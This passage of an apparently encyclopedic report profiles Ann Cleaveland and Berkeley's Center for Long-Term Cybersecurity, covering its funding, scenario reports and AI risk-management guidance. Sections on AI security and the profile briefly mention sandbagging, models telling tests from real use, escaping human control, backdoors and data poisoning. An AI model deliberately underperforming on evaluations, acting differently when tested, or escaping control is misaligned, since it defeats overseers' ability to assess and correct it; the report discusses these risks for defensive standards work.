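# Ann Cleaveland and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity on AI security

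## Ann Cleaveland and the center she directs

Ann Cleaveland is the executive director of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a multidisciplinary research center at the University of California, Berkeley. CLTC studies how cybersecurity may change over the coming years. It publishes detailed scenarios of possible digital futures and writes risk-management guidance for companies that build artificial intelligence. It also runs a clinic in which supervised students give free security help to organizations that cannot afford their own. Cleaveland co-founded the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, a network of such programs, in 2021 and now chairs it.

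### Career

Before joining CLTC, Cleaveland was Senior Director of Strategic Planning at the ClimateWorks Foundation, where she worked with a large group of donors on a more strategic and science-based response to climate change, according to Security Weekly's listing for a podcast interview with her, *The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2020). She holds a B.A. from Rice University and an MBA in sustainable management from the Presidio Graduate School.

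Cleaveland's published biographies do not say when she joined CLTC or when she took charge of it. The center's first head was Betsy Cooper, a lawyer who had worked at the US Department of Homeland Security, according to the Aspen Institute's page on her. Cleaveland held the post by mid-2020, when Security Weekly interviewed her about a study that CLTC had carried out with the consulting firm Booz Allen. The study used interviews with people at board level to examine how company boards can oversee cyber risk effectively.

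She has also served as interim executive director of the Berkeley Institute for Data Science, a campus research hub founded in 2013. The dates are again missing, but she probably held the post while at CLTC, since Security Weekly puts ClimateWorks before CLTC and does not mention the institute. Berkeley advertised for a permanent executive director in April 2024. The notice, *BIDS Executive Director (0379U) Job 66626*, describes a manager and fundraiser who works under a faculty director.

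Tech Policy Press's contributor page *Ann Cleaveland* lists her research interests as "cybersecurity futures, digital risk communications, and governance of cyber and AI risk." Digital risk communications means telling people about online dangers in a way they can use. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Ann Cleaveland* lists "governance of cyber risk" without mentioning AI, and adds secure clean energy, which connects to her earlier climate work. AI is one part of her wider interest in how institutions prepare for digital threats, and her public arguments about AI mostly start from that interest.

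### The center and its money

CLTC began with a gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large private grantmaker in California. In November 2014 the foundation announced $45 million for three new university programs on cybersecurity policy, split equally between MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It argued that governments and companies were each working alone to stop current attackers, and that few people were working out sensible long-term policy. MIT was to develop measurements and models for policymakers, Stanford was to study trustworthiness and the governance of networks, and Berkeley's center was to assess the range of paths that cybersecurity might take.

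The Hewlett Foundation awarded Berkeley $15 million on 20 November 2014 for a term of 60 months, according to its grant record, *UC Berkeley*. The grant was for research on "possible security scenarios" and the technical, political and economic forces that meet in them, with scholars from law, computer science, public policy and engineering working together. The scenario reports the center later published were therefore part of its founding plan, agreed before Cleaveland arrived. Berkeley's own notices give 2015 as the founding year, presumably because the center opened after the money came.

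The five years from that date ended in late 2019, and the center has since relied on several donors. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* thanks Hewlett for adding to the center's reserves that year, and also thanks Google, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It lists Fortinet, Meta, Okta and Repsol as partners in the scenario project. Google and Meta also develop general-purpose AI models, the kind of product for which CLTC writes safety guidance, but the report links Google's money to the clinics and Meta's to the scenarios, and does not link either company to the AI guidance.

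Some of the money for that guidance came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* records a grant of $25,000 in July 2021 for work on AI standards, and Open Philanthropy followed with $20,000 in April 2022. Open Philanthropy (2024) described a later grant of $200,000 as support for risk-management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards. Each time, a separate organization, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also received a grant for related work.

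### Who runs the center and who writes its reports

Ann Cleaveland is CLTC's executive director, not its chief scholar. She builds partnerships, manages daily operations and oversees the center's strategy, according to Lawfare's contributor page *Ann Cleaveland*. CLTC is part of Berkeley's School of Information and also has faculty directors, professors who serve for a term. Chris Hoofnagle and Andrew Reddie finished their terms as co-directors in 2023, and Marti Hearst, then the school's interim dean, succeeded them.

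Her role in the research itself is less clear, because two of Berkeley's job notices describe it differently. UC Berkeley's *Associate/Full Researcher* (2024) sought a research director who would "set the intellectual agenda and future direction of CLTC" and supervise its academic staff, including those working on AI, while the executive director and a small administrative staff handled daily operations. Two years later, UC Berkeley's *Deputy Director (0378U)* sought someone to support the executive director in "strategic, intellectual and operational leadership" of the programs in cyber and AI security. The deputy's duties include reviewing research before publication. Job notices record what an employer wanted, so they are weak evidence of who chose a given topic. Together, these two suggest that Cleaveland has real influence over what the center takes on, but they give no reason to treat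 her as the source of any particular finding.

The center's reports usually make clear who wrote them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the center's best-known guidance for AI developers, lists eight authors, and Cleaveland is not among them. Six worked at CLTC, one came from a partner laboratory on campus and one from Berkeley's AI research lab.

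This report therefore attributes each CLTC publication to its listed authors, and attributes to Cleaveland only the views she has signed or stated in public. As director, she is answerable for the center's choice of projects and partners, but she does not necessarily hold every opinion it publishes. Attribution is harder at events. In January 2024, for example, she presented the center's scenarios for 2030 at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos and led a discussion of them with Ken Xie, the chief executive of Fortinet, one of the project's partners. Her remarks at such events are her own, but she is not the author of a report merely because she presented it.

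### The AI Security Initiative

Most of CLTC's work on AI comes from its AI Security Initiative. In their letter in the center's 2023 annual report, the directors wrote that the initiative launched "five years ago", which means 2018 or, if they were counting from early 2024, 2019. Either way, it began well before ChatGPT made AI a common subject for policymakers.

Its first director was Jessica Newman, who trained in anthropology and public policy. According to *Jessica Newman*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, she compares national AI policies and studies ways to hold organizations accountable for the AI they build or use. She was previously an AI policy specialist for the Future of Life Institute, later a funder of the program's fellowships.

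The initiative set out to study the effects of AI on global security. According to Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, an early report, Newman's *Toward AI Security*, proposed a framework for thinking about AI security, applied it to the strategies and policies of ten countries, and found large gaps in policy and opportunities for cooperation among all ten.

The program then moved from comparing governments' plans to writing material that developers and agencies could use. In 2023 Newman published a taxonomy of the properties that make an AI system trustworthy, and a team led by Anthony Barrett published the first version of the guidance for general-purpose AI. Around the same time, the initiative worked with Washington State to interview its employees about how they used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and what rules they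 wanted. The state planned to use the answers in its guidelines for buying and using such tools.

By 2026 the initiative's director was Nada Madkour, who holds a doctorate in cybersecurity. Her profile, *Nada Madkour*, lists her specialties as AI standards and policy, transparency and documentation, and risk-management frameworks. She was promoted from within. Tech Policy Press's contributor page, *Nada Madkour*, still lists her as a non-resident research fellow and senior standards researcher at the initiative, and she co-wrote the 2025 guidance with seven others. Her appointment fits the program's gradual shift toward standards.

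There is no record of what Cleaveland did in founding the AI initiative, and her current title as director does not show that she founded it. The center's annual report says only that "we launched" it, and because it is unclear when she became director, she may not have been in charge at the time. Her biographies at Tech Policy Press and MIT credit her with co-founding the clinics consortium, but not the AI initiative.

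### Two senses of AI security

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack or protecting society from harm done with AI or by it. Attacks on AI systems include poisoning a model's training data so that it later misbehaves, and planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behavior. A thief may also copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. The second meaning covers criminals who use a model to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), machine-made disinformation campaigns, and AI systems that cause harm without being told to.

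A specialist in one of these jobs may know little about the other. Guarding a file of weights takes ordinary computer security, while judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes knowledge of weapons. The jobs also overlap. An attacker can use a stolen model against third parties, and a hijacked AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) is both the target of an attack and the cause of the harm that follows.

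CLTC works both on protecting AI systems from attack and on preventing the harm they could do. *Toward AI Security* looked at the robustness of AI systems from a cybersecurity standpoint, while the initiative's wider program covered automated cyberattacks, disinformation and new forms of warfare. The guidance by Barrett and colleagues covers both kinds of work. They advise developers to protect their models' weights and to consider training only on trusted data, partly because backdoors may be impossible to remove. They also advise developers to assess whether a model could help with cyber, chemical or biological weapons, manipulate people, or escape human control. They recommend giving an AI system only the access and powers its task requires, a principle borrowed from conventional computer security. This serves both aims, because a system with few powers is less useful to whoever hijacks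 it and can do less harm through its own errors.

Cleaveland's own writing also covers both senses of AI security. An article on the World Economic Forum's author page *Ann Cleaveland* opens in a laboratory in Cambridge, England, where a team from the consulting firm Capgemini had spent a week taking apart a humanoid robot. The team found persistent connections to servers in the robot's country of origin and microphones that sent audio to closed-source software. The Bluetooth system had a publicly listed flaw that let an attacker inject commands. Although the team owned the robot, they could not tell what it was running. This example concerns the security of an AI system itself, in this case a physical one that operates around people. Her case for the clinics concerns the other sense, the defense of small organizations against attackers who have AI.

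### The AI Policy Hub

The initiative also trained researchers through the AI Policy Hub, which it launched in March 2022 with the CITRIS Policy Lab. The lab studies technology and society at CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, the lab's director, ran the hub together. According to the announcement, CITRIS (2022), researchers would learn to develop "effective governance and policy frameworks" for AI, and the first group would start that fall.

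Each year the Hub took six Berkeley graduate students from a range of departments. Each fellow researched one AI policy question, with mentoring from faculty and staff, training sessions and introductions to policymakers, and presented the results at a public symposium in the spring. The Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023) records a $600,000 grant for the program, many times what Open Philanthropy gave the initiative for its standards work in those years.

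Many of the projects were technical work meant for use in policy. Students in the second cohort, in 2023–24, worked on preventing deception by language models and on proofs that would let the public verify that an AI system is fair without trusting its owner. In the third cohort, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*, Syomantak Chaudhuri studied differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. Chaudhuri asked how users could choose their own level of privacy without making the model unreliable. Mengyu Han, a public policy student, studied how best to gather reports of AI incidents so that rules could be based on evidence of what goes wrong. Audrey Mitchell, from the law school, examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings.

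The effect on policy is hard to establish. In March 2026, CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* looked back on three cohorts, with 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisors in total, and said the fellows had "helped to embed technical defense into national policy." It named no law, agency or rule that a fellow had changed, so the influence on national policy remains the organizers' claim. Training 18 researchers is still a solid result.

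The fellowship appears to have ended. The third cohort presented its work on 22 April 2025, at an event that the CITRIS Policy Lab called the culmination of the program. In March 2026, when a fourth cohort would have been well into its year, CITRIS still gave the number of cohorts as three and wrote about them in the past tense. It did not say outright that the Hub had closed.

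## Scenarios of future cybersecurity: 2020, 2025 and 2030

CLTC's founding grant was for research on scenarios, and the center has since published three main sets of them, about the years 2020, 2025 and 2030. A scenario is a detailed story of a possible future that people use to test their plans. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability: for example, a 30 percent chance that a cyberattack shuts down a national power grid before 2030. Forecasters who make many such claims build up a record that others can check. Scenario writers usually give no probabilities. They hold that there are too many possible futures to judge by anything but plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate the odds, as Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) explain in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*

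Royal Dutch Shell pioneered scenario planning in the 1970s, when oil shocks upset the energy industry's assumptions, and a firm called Global Business Network developed it further in the 1990s. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) adopted it for *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*, published in 2016. Its writers thought the report might be one of the first attempts to use scenarios to shape a research agenda at a university.

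### How the method works

CLTC began by looking for driving forces, the changes that could push the future one way or another. In May 2015 it brought together people from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and asked them to look beyond computer security to areas such as health care, markets and social norms. It reasoned that surprises often come from forces that seem unrelated until they interact. Graduate students then concentrated on the forces that were both very important and very uncertain. A force whose direction is clear belongs in every scenario, so it does not help distinguish them.

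Each story combines the forces differently and follows the consequences. The drafters' rule was to simplify, exaggerate the most important elements and then add the complexity back in. They also invented events. In one story, teenagers in Iowa City shut down their school's virtual classroom to get out of a final exam. The prank is an example of what people might start to notice if the story's logic were coming true, not a prediction.

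In the two later rounds, CLTC and its partners took the finished stories to workshops in several countries and compared the reactions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses much the same method. In its *STS Scenarios Workshop Facilitation Guide* (2023), a coordinator divides participants into four groups with mixed backgrounds and gives each group one scenario, to find measures that would help in most or all of them. For instance, keeping offline copies of its records helps a hospital whether its attackers are teenagers or a foreign government, while relying entirely on one company's AI defenses helps only if those defenses work.

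Slides from a June 2019 workshop, NSI's *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019), show another way to turn scenarios into decisions. Participants charted possible outcomes by likelihood and by how good or bad they would be for US interests. One outcome was a collapse of institutions that depend on trust, because nobody could detect manipulated data any longer. The presenters then matched the outcomes to four responses: prevent, maximize, invest smartly or hedge. This reintroduced probability, though only as a rough, subjective ranking. A budget is hard to divide without some view of the odds, although the 2020 scenarios were written in the belief that there was little use in debating which story was likelier.

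The same drafters said they would count a set of scenarios as successful if it gave people insight into futures in which cybersecurity means something different, has higher stakes and involves more kinds of actors. They did not judge scenarios by their accuracy. Insight is an easy standard to meet, since almost any attentive reader can report one. The 2019 presenters set a harder standard by defining policy success as preventing very bad events, softening shocks, leaving adversaries less room for surprise and seizing opportunities. By that definition, scenarios succeed only if somebody acts differently because of them and does better as a result.

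### Five stories about 2020

Three graduate students, Daniel Griffin, Elaine Sedenberg and Richmond Wong, wrote the first drafts of the 2020 scenarios. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor and then the center's faculty director, guided them with Jesse Goldhammer, an associate dean, and Betsy Cooper, the executive director at the time. More than 100 other people contributed, but Cleaveland does not appear in the credits.

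In "The new normal", people assume that thieves will steal their data and that nobody will protect them, so some go offline and others fight back. In "Omega", the scenario closest to AI, algorithms can predict and manipulate what a single person will do. In "Bubble 2.0", the advertising business behind the big internet companies collapses, and criminals compete with firms for the data left behind. In "Intentional internet of things", networked sensors help cities manage water, health care and climate change, but hackers quietly repurpose the sensors. In "Sensorium", wearable devices track emotions, which blackmailers and hostile governments exploit.

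In four of the five scenarios, the new danger comes much more from what others can learn about people or do to them with data than from damage to computers. The drafters concluded that the meaning of "cybersecurity" would widen, just as "national security" grew to include the economy and the environment after the Cold War.

Weber stressed that the stories were not predictions, according to the university's announcement, *Cybersecurity report imagines threat scenarios* (2016). *Post Mortem on the Center for Long Term Cybersecurity*, a link posted on the discussion site LessWrong, nevertheless introduces them as scenarios that CLTC "predicted".

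### Four stories about 2025

CLTC developed the next set in 2018 with the Institute for Public Research at CNA, a US nonprofit research organization. SANS Institute's *Plan for Risk on a Global Scale* also lists the World Economic Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity as a partner. Weber and Dawn Thomas, a CNA analyst, presented the project in CNA's podcast *Cybersecurity Futures 2025*. Cleaveland has no documented role in this round and may not yet have joined the center.

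In "Quantum leap", a few governments try and fail to stop the spread of quantum computers, and the technology reaches other countries and criminal networks. In "The new wiggle room", sensors and machine learning make information about people so exact that the small uncertainties that smooth social life disappear, and people take on several identities to regain some of that uncertainty. "Barlow's revenge" is named after John Perry Barlow, who argued that governments should leave the internet alone. In that scenario, after catastrophic security failures, some countries hand control to technology companies while others put the internet under state control. In "Trust us", companies hand their security to an AI system.

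Workshop participants differed widely on who they expected to rescue them. In Palo Alto, they said the large firms would have to do it. In Munich, they said that Europe had no such firms and that they did not trust governments with the task, so perhaps a citizens' movement would step in. In Singapore, they said that things probably would not go badly wrong, and that the government would fix them if they did.

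The team concluded from these discussions that light regulation would not last, because it was not making the digital world secure. It also expected job losses from technology to destabilize markets and states. Its boldest claim was that people who manipulate data would replace data thieves as the greatest security challenge, for example by making subtle fake videos or small changes to an AI model's training data.

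### The 2030 round

CLTC wrote a smaller set of scenarios about the aftermath of the pandemic, which CNI recommended in *Scenarios for the Post Pandemic Future of Cybersecurity*. Andrew Reddie and Ruby Booth then led CLTC's work on four stories about 2030, written between January and April 2023. From May to September, CLTC and its partners held workshops in Dubai, Washington, Kigali, New Delhi and Singapore, and online for Europe and the UK. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023), which appeared on 5 December 2023, presents the results and covers how participants reacted. CLTC released the stories in a separate document, which Lynch links to in *Berkeley CLTC Report "CyberSecurity Futures 2030*.

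Cleaveland is one of five lead authors in this round, with Matthew Nagamine of CLTC, Alison Vernon and Thomas of CNA, and Alan Cohn, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official. She also signed the foreword with Thomas and Akshay Joshi of the Forum. In October 2023 she introduced the scenarios at a public seminar, according to CNA's *National Security Seminar October 2023* (2023). Earlier that year she wrote an article on 2030 with Joanna Bouckaert of the Forum (Fraser, *Seven trends that could shape the future of cybersecurity in 2030*, 2023).

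The main finding of Cleaveland and her co-authors was that participants at every workshop feared technology and crime were advancing faster than anyone could make digital products and information trustworthy. The authors concluded that security work would shift from keeping information secret and available to protecting its integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and provenance (where it came from). Convincing fake video is a problem of this kind because it can do harm without anyone breaking into a computer.

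Participants mentioned AI and automation about ten times as often as any other technology. The authors warned against reading too much into this, because people interpret stories about the future through whatever is on their minds, and companies had just begun to sell large language models. The authors still judged the biggest threat to be more human than technical. They expected AI to take over many entry-level technical jobs and raise demand for people who can supervise it, and they advised leaders to use regulation to counter the harms of AI products.

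Participants' views of regulation varied with their countries' wealth. Those in developed economies saw it as protection against large technology companies. Those in emerging economies wanted rules that could keep pace with innovation, and those in developing economies complained that having so few rules made their countries a testing ground for others. In Kigali, people worried that developers were building AI models without African data. Europeans asked how they could know which products were safe if foreign companies developed their AI. The authors admit that one workshop in New Delhi cannot represent India, nor one in Kigali Africa, so these contrasts are better treated as leads than as survey results.

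The workshops are also weaker evidence for the shift toward integrity than they appear, because the organizers already had the idea. The team behind the 2025 scenarios had argued for it in 2019. *7 trends that could shape the future of cybersecurity in 2030*, a March 2023 article by Cleaveland and Bouckaert based on earlier workshops, makes the point in nearly the same words as the December report. The later participants may still have agreed independently.

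The practical advice is often thin. For example, in a table that matches priorities with actions, leaders who think a cyber-educated public is critical are advised to educate the next generation and train all citizens, which mostly restates the priority.

### How the 2025 stories turned out

In May 2025, Weber and Nick Merrill, who directs Berkeley's Daylight Lab, compared the 2025 scenarios with events. In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, they credit the project with two successes (Merrill and Weber, 2025). The first was expecting technologies such as AI to advance in sudden jumps, as generative AI did from 2022. The second was expecting governments to treat advanced technology as a national asset, as the United States did through chipmaking subsidies and export controls.

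They also say the project underestimated two trends. Governments and companies merged their capabilities faster than expected. Their example is OpenAI, which combined a nonprofit with a for-profit business and worked with defense agencies. Synthetic media (AI-made sound, images and video) also did more than expected to make people doubt what they see.

Merrill and Weber list the movement of talent as one of two outright misses. Researchers who changed jobs between AI companies took crucial knowledge with them, which made immigration policy part of technology policy. The other miss was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. It spread mainly because criminals found a better business model, renting out their tools to others. Merrill and Weber call this miss "ironic and unacceptable" because they could have consulted experts who already understood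 the economics of such crime.

The project probably missed ransomware partly because of its boldest claim, that manipulation was replacing theft as the main danger. Ransomware makes data unavailable and is the work of ordinary extortionists, so a team convinced of that claim had less reason to write a scenario about it. Cleaveland and her co-authors mentioned ransomware in 2023 but still expected the availability of information to matter less.

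Merrill and Weber put attacks through suppliers in a separate category, along with the pandemic, as things they could not have foreseen. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. But the NotPetya malware had already spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, a year before CLTC and CNA developed the scenarios, so it would be fairer to say that they missed this kind of attack.

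They were grading their own work. They were candid about the failures, but the two successes are very general, and they did not go through the four stories event by event. An outside reviewer might have asked how much of "Quantum leap" had happened.

### "Trust us" and AI cyber defense in 2026

The "Trust us" scenario is worth checking in detail because it is about AI and makes fairly definite claims. After insecurity nearly destroys the internet economy, companies hand their defense to SafetyNet, a network of AI systems that detects intrusions and patches flaws in real time. The internet splits into a very secure part, where SafetyNet monitors everything that happens, and the old internet, which is more private but more dangerous. People also come to distrust an AI that can explain its decisions and predict exactly what they want to hear.

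By late 2026, parts of this scenario were familiar. AI could find and help fix software flaws, and Anthropic had given selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model for that purpose under a program called Project Glasswing. The limited access also resembles the scenario, in which SafetyNet makes the digital world safe mainly for big institutions. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built Aloha, a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to simulate attacks on an organization's network so that defenders can work out how an intruder got in. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that a human analyst starts the process by describing the attack in plain language.

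Repair was much slower than the real-time repair in the story, and people still had to do the work. The SANS Institute reported that US civilian agencies had until 26 March 2026 to fix certain flaws in cameras and industrial controllers that were on the government's list of flaws attackers were already using. Installing updates was not enough to fix the controllers. By June, the security vendor Tech Jack Solutions (2026) was telling clients to prepare for a three-day limit on fixing listed flaws.

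One reason is that a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's June panel, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast said security teams had to check each fix carefully before using it. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable warned that companies would often need more staff alongside their AI systems, though many executives expected to need fewer.

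The story also gives attackers no comparable AI, and SafetyNet simply overwhelms them. But by December 2025, AI models that carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own looked unavoidable, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). The internet also hasn't split into a watched zone and a private one. "Trust us" was therefore right about what AI would be able to do and largely wrong about the conditions. A company that had planned around the story would have worried about surveillance, when its more urgent problem in 2026 was finding people to test and install patches before attackers could use the flaws.

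### Hindsight and better decisions

A critic could object that the scenarios are too easy to match to events in 2026. A story with enough detail will match something, and a sympathetic reader can attribute the mismatches to timing. A match six years later is also weak evidence of foresight if the story already seemed true when it was published. When the 2025 scenarios were new, a SANS Institute article listed developments in China, Russia and elsewhere as signs that some of them were "already happening".

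The success rate of a similar project depends on how strictly its predictions are judged. Dark Reading's *Automation & Pervasive, Connected Technology to Pose Cyber Threats in 2030* describes a review of 19 predictions, made in 2012, about technology in 2020. Nine (47 percent) had become mainstream, and 17 (89 percent) had come true "to some extent".

Defenders of the method reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people, so they need not come true. *Scenario planning*, a LessWrong essay, describes two ways they can do this. People who have chosen good early indicators can recognize which future they are in and act quickly, and they can base plans on features that appear in every scenario. This is a reasonable answer, but scenarios can still be criticized for failing to prepare people. A set with no indicator for ransomware did not prepare its readers for ransomware, whatever else they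 learned from it.

J. Peter Scoblic, who studies how people think about the future, is sympathetic to scenarios, but in Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020) he objected to planners who behave as if nothing could be known about the future. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), which he wrote with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since developed a five-step procedure for doing so, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Like CLTC, it favors driving forces that are both important and uncertain, but it adds questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities. For "Trust us", one question might have been whether most large US companies would let software install security patches without human approval by the end of 2025. The answers would have shown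 early whether the world was moving toward that scenario, and nobody could have reinterpreted them afterwards.

There is little evidence that scenarios improve decisions. In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi called the evidence for any effect on executives' judgment "almost nonexistent" and found that the few experiments conflicted. They had run three field experiments of their own, in which experts judged long-range investments. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found that working with several scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in the scenario they were using and fell if it did badly. The experiments therefore show that scenarios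 can change experts' judgments, but not that the new judgments are better. They also suggest that whoever writes the scenarios has some influence over the conclusions.

Scenario planning has changed organizations' plans in individual cases. The 2016 article describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron. After working through scenarios, its managers reduced its dependence on Enron, and the credit union survived the company's collapse in 2001. But organizations often resist such changes, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) compares this resistance to an immune reaction.

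No comparable case is on record for CLTC's scenarios. Neither Merrill and Weber nor Cleaveland and her co-authors name an organization that changed a plan because of the scenarios. Cleaveland and her co-authors deferred working with decision-makers on their own priorities until the project's next phase.

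## Risk-management guidance for general-purpose AI and AI agents

Researchers at the center's AI Security Initiative and their co-authors have written two main guides, known as profiles, on how companies that build AI should find and reduce its dangers. One covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks, including some the developer did not plan for. The other covers AI agents. Both build on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a US government document. Cleaveland did not write either profile.

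### The four functions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and describes results to aim for without prescribing methods, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). NIST divided risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies and who is responsible for what. Map means identifying the risks in the setting where people will use the system. Measure means assessing how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, with numbers where possible, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains. Manage means deciding whether to reduce, avoid or accept each risk.

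For example, a bank that screens loan applications with AI would name a manager responsible for the system (Govern). It would identify who could be denied a loan because of the system's errors (Map), compare error rates for different groups of applicants (Measure), and then correct, restrict or withdraw the system (Manage). Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Map 1.5, which covers how much risk the organization will tolerate. A profile adapts these subcategories to one kind of technology or use.

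The developer of a general-purpose model, unlike the bank, cannot know everything its system will be used for. Barrett and colleagues gave three reasons for writing a separate profile for these models. Many other products depend on the same few models, so one flaw can spread widely. The models make some kinds of misuse easier, such as producing disinformation. They also develop abilities and weaknesses that their developers did not expect. The researchers concluded that developers of these models should assess risks more often and look further ahead than developers of simpler systems.

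When the first Berkeley version appeared, NIST had no profile for this technology. NIST published its own Generative AI Profile in July 2024, with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. In version 1.1, published in January 2025, Barrett and colleagues added the actions they thought most useful.

### Version 1.1 of the general-purpose profile

Barrett and colleagues wrote the guidance mainly for developers of the largest and most capable models. This includes developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download and those who keep a model for internal use, since staff could misuse it too. Outside evaluators, regulators, and companies that build products on somebody else's model can also use parts of the guidance. It does not cover small systems with a single narrow purpose.

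Under the guidance, an organization should take on a task if it has, or could develop, enough knowledge and skill to do it usefully, or if it has substantially more than others in the supply chain. The original developer should therefore run the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, look for foreseeable misuse, and pass on what it learns. A company that turns the model into a medical chatbot, for example, should study the risks of medical advice, ask the developer for missing information, and report serious flaws back. If that company trains the model further on its own data, it should consider following the guidance for original developers too, because extra training often gives a model new capabilities.

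The authors suggest three lines of defense within a single company. The first is the research team, which reports to the chief executive. The second and third are a risk-management team and an internal audit team, which both report to the board. This way, the people who want to release a model are not the only ones who judge whether it is safe.

Because the full guidance covers dozens of subcategories, Barrett and colleagues list nine high-priority steps as the minimum:

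1. Check each of the other steps before any major decision to develop or deploy a model (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risk tasks that the organization is well placed to do (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects, including effects on people's rights (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
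6. Have red teams, testers who act as adversaries, look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1).
7. Keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report the risks inside and outside the organization, including to regulators, users and affected communities (Govern 4.2).

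A companion document matches the guidance to other rules, including ISO/IEC 23894 (an international standard for managing AI risk), the European Union's AI Act, and voluntary commitments by AI companies. A company can use the document to see which legal duties or promises a piece of safety work also helps meet.

A profile like this needs constant updating. Barrett and colleagues finished it before the EU had drafted its final code of practice for general-purpose models. It also lists reporting duties under a US executive order that President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, the month the profile came out. Barrett and colleagues planned annual updates, and version 1.1 was the first, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Version 1.1 has more material than the 2023 version on manipulation, on models that can tell a test from real use, and on "sandbagging",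 when a model deliberately does badly in a test of dangerous capabilities. Another update was due in early 2026 on that schedule, but it is unclear whether one appeared.

### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is unusually good at writing software. Under Map 1.5, it sets its risk tolerance, preferably before it has a finished product it is eager to sell. Barrett and colleagues advise against accepting any substantial chance of severe harm that the company has not adequately reduced. They quote NIST's view that when catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them.

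The company might decide not to release a model that enables an amateur to break into a hospital's network. Since its testers could miss something, it might set the limit lower and refuse to release a model that gives an amateur substantial help with any part of such an attack. The guidance calls this buffer a margin of safety, an idea engineers in other fields also use. The company should write down the limit, the criteria and assumptions behind it, and the uses it will forbid.

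The company then chooses its measurements under Measure 1.1, starting with the most serious risks. A benchmark, a standard set of test problems, can measure how well the model writes code but cannot easily measure how much it would help an amateur attacker, so the company also needs people who know both computer security and language models. Barrett and colleagues cite guidance from the AI company Anthropic that such experts need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its real capabilities in one field. The experts should test an early version and then the final one, taking into account the software tools that customers could connect to it. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, they should also check whether its safeguards survive further training by outsiders.

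For this step, the company records the measurements it chose, the ones it considered and rejected, and the risks it will not measure, with a reason for each. Risks that nobody can measure yet go into a register for later review. Without the written record, a reader could not tell whether testers had looked for a risk and not found it or had never looked.

Suppose the model stays within the limit when tested alone but exceeds it when tested with software tools. Under Manage 1.1, the company decides whether to go ahead, and it has to consider likely misuses as well as the intended use. Its own policy rules out releasing this version, but the company could add safeguards and test again, or reduce what the model can do.

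If a later version passes, the authors recommend a staged release for any model whose weights the company wants to publish. The company first offers the model only through its own service, where it can still withdraw access. It publishes the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. It should record the safeguards it considered and the reasons for its choices. Much of this belongs in a system card, a public account of a model's tests and risks, but the company can leave out details that would help attackers.

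The company makes many of the decisions itself throughout the process. Barrett and colleagues say that thresholds should reflect widely shared ideas of unacceptable harm as well as the company's own risk tolerance, but they give no figure for an acceptable risk. A company could follow every step and still choose a lenient limit, though an auditor who had the records could see that it had.

### What agents change

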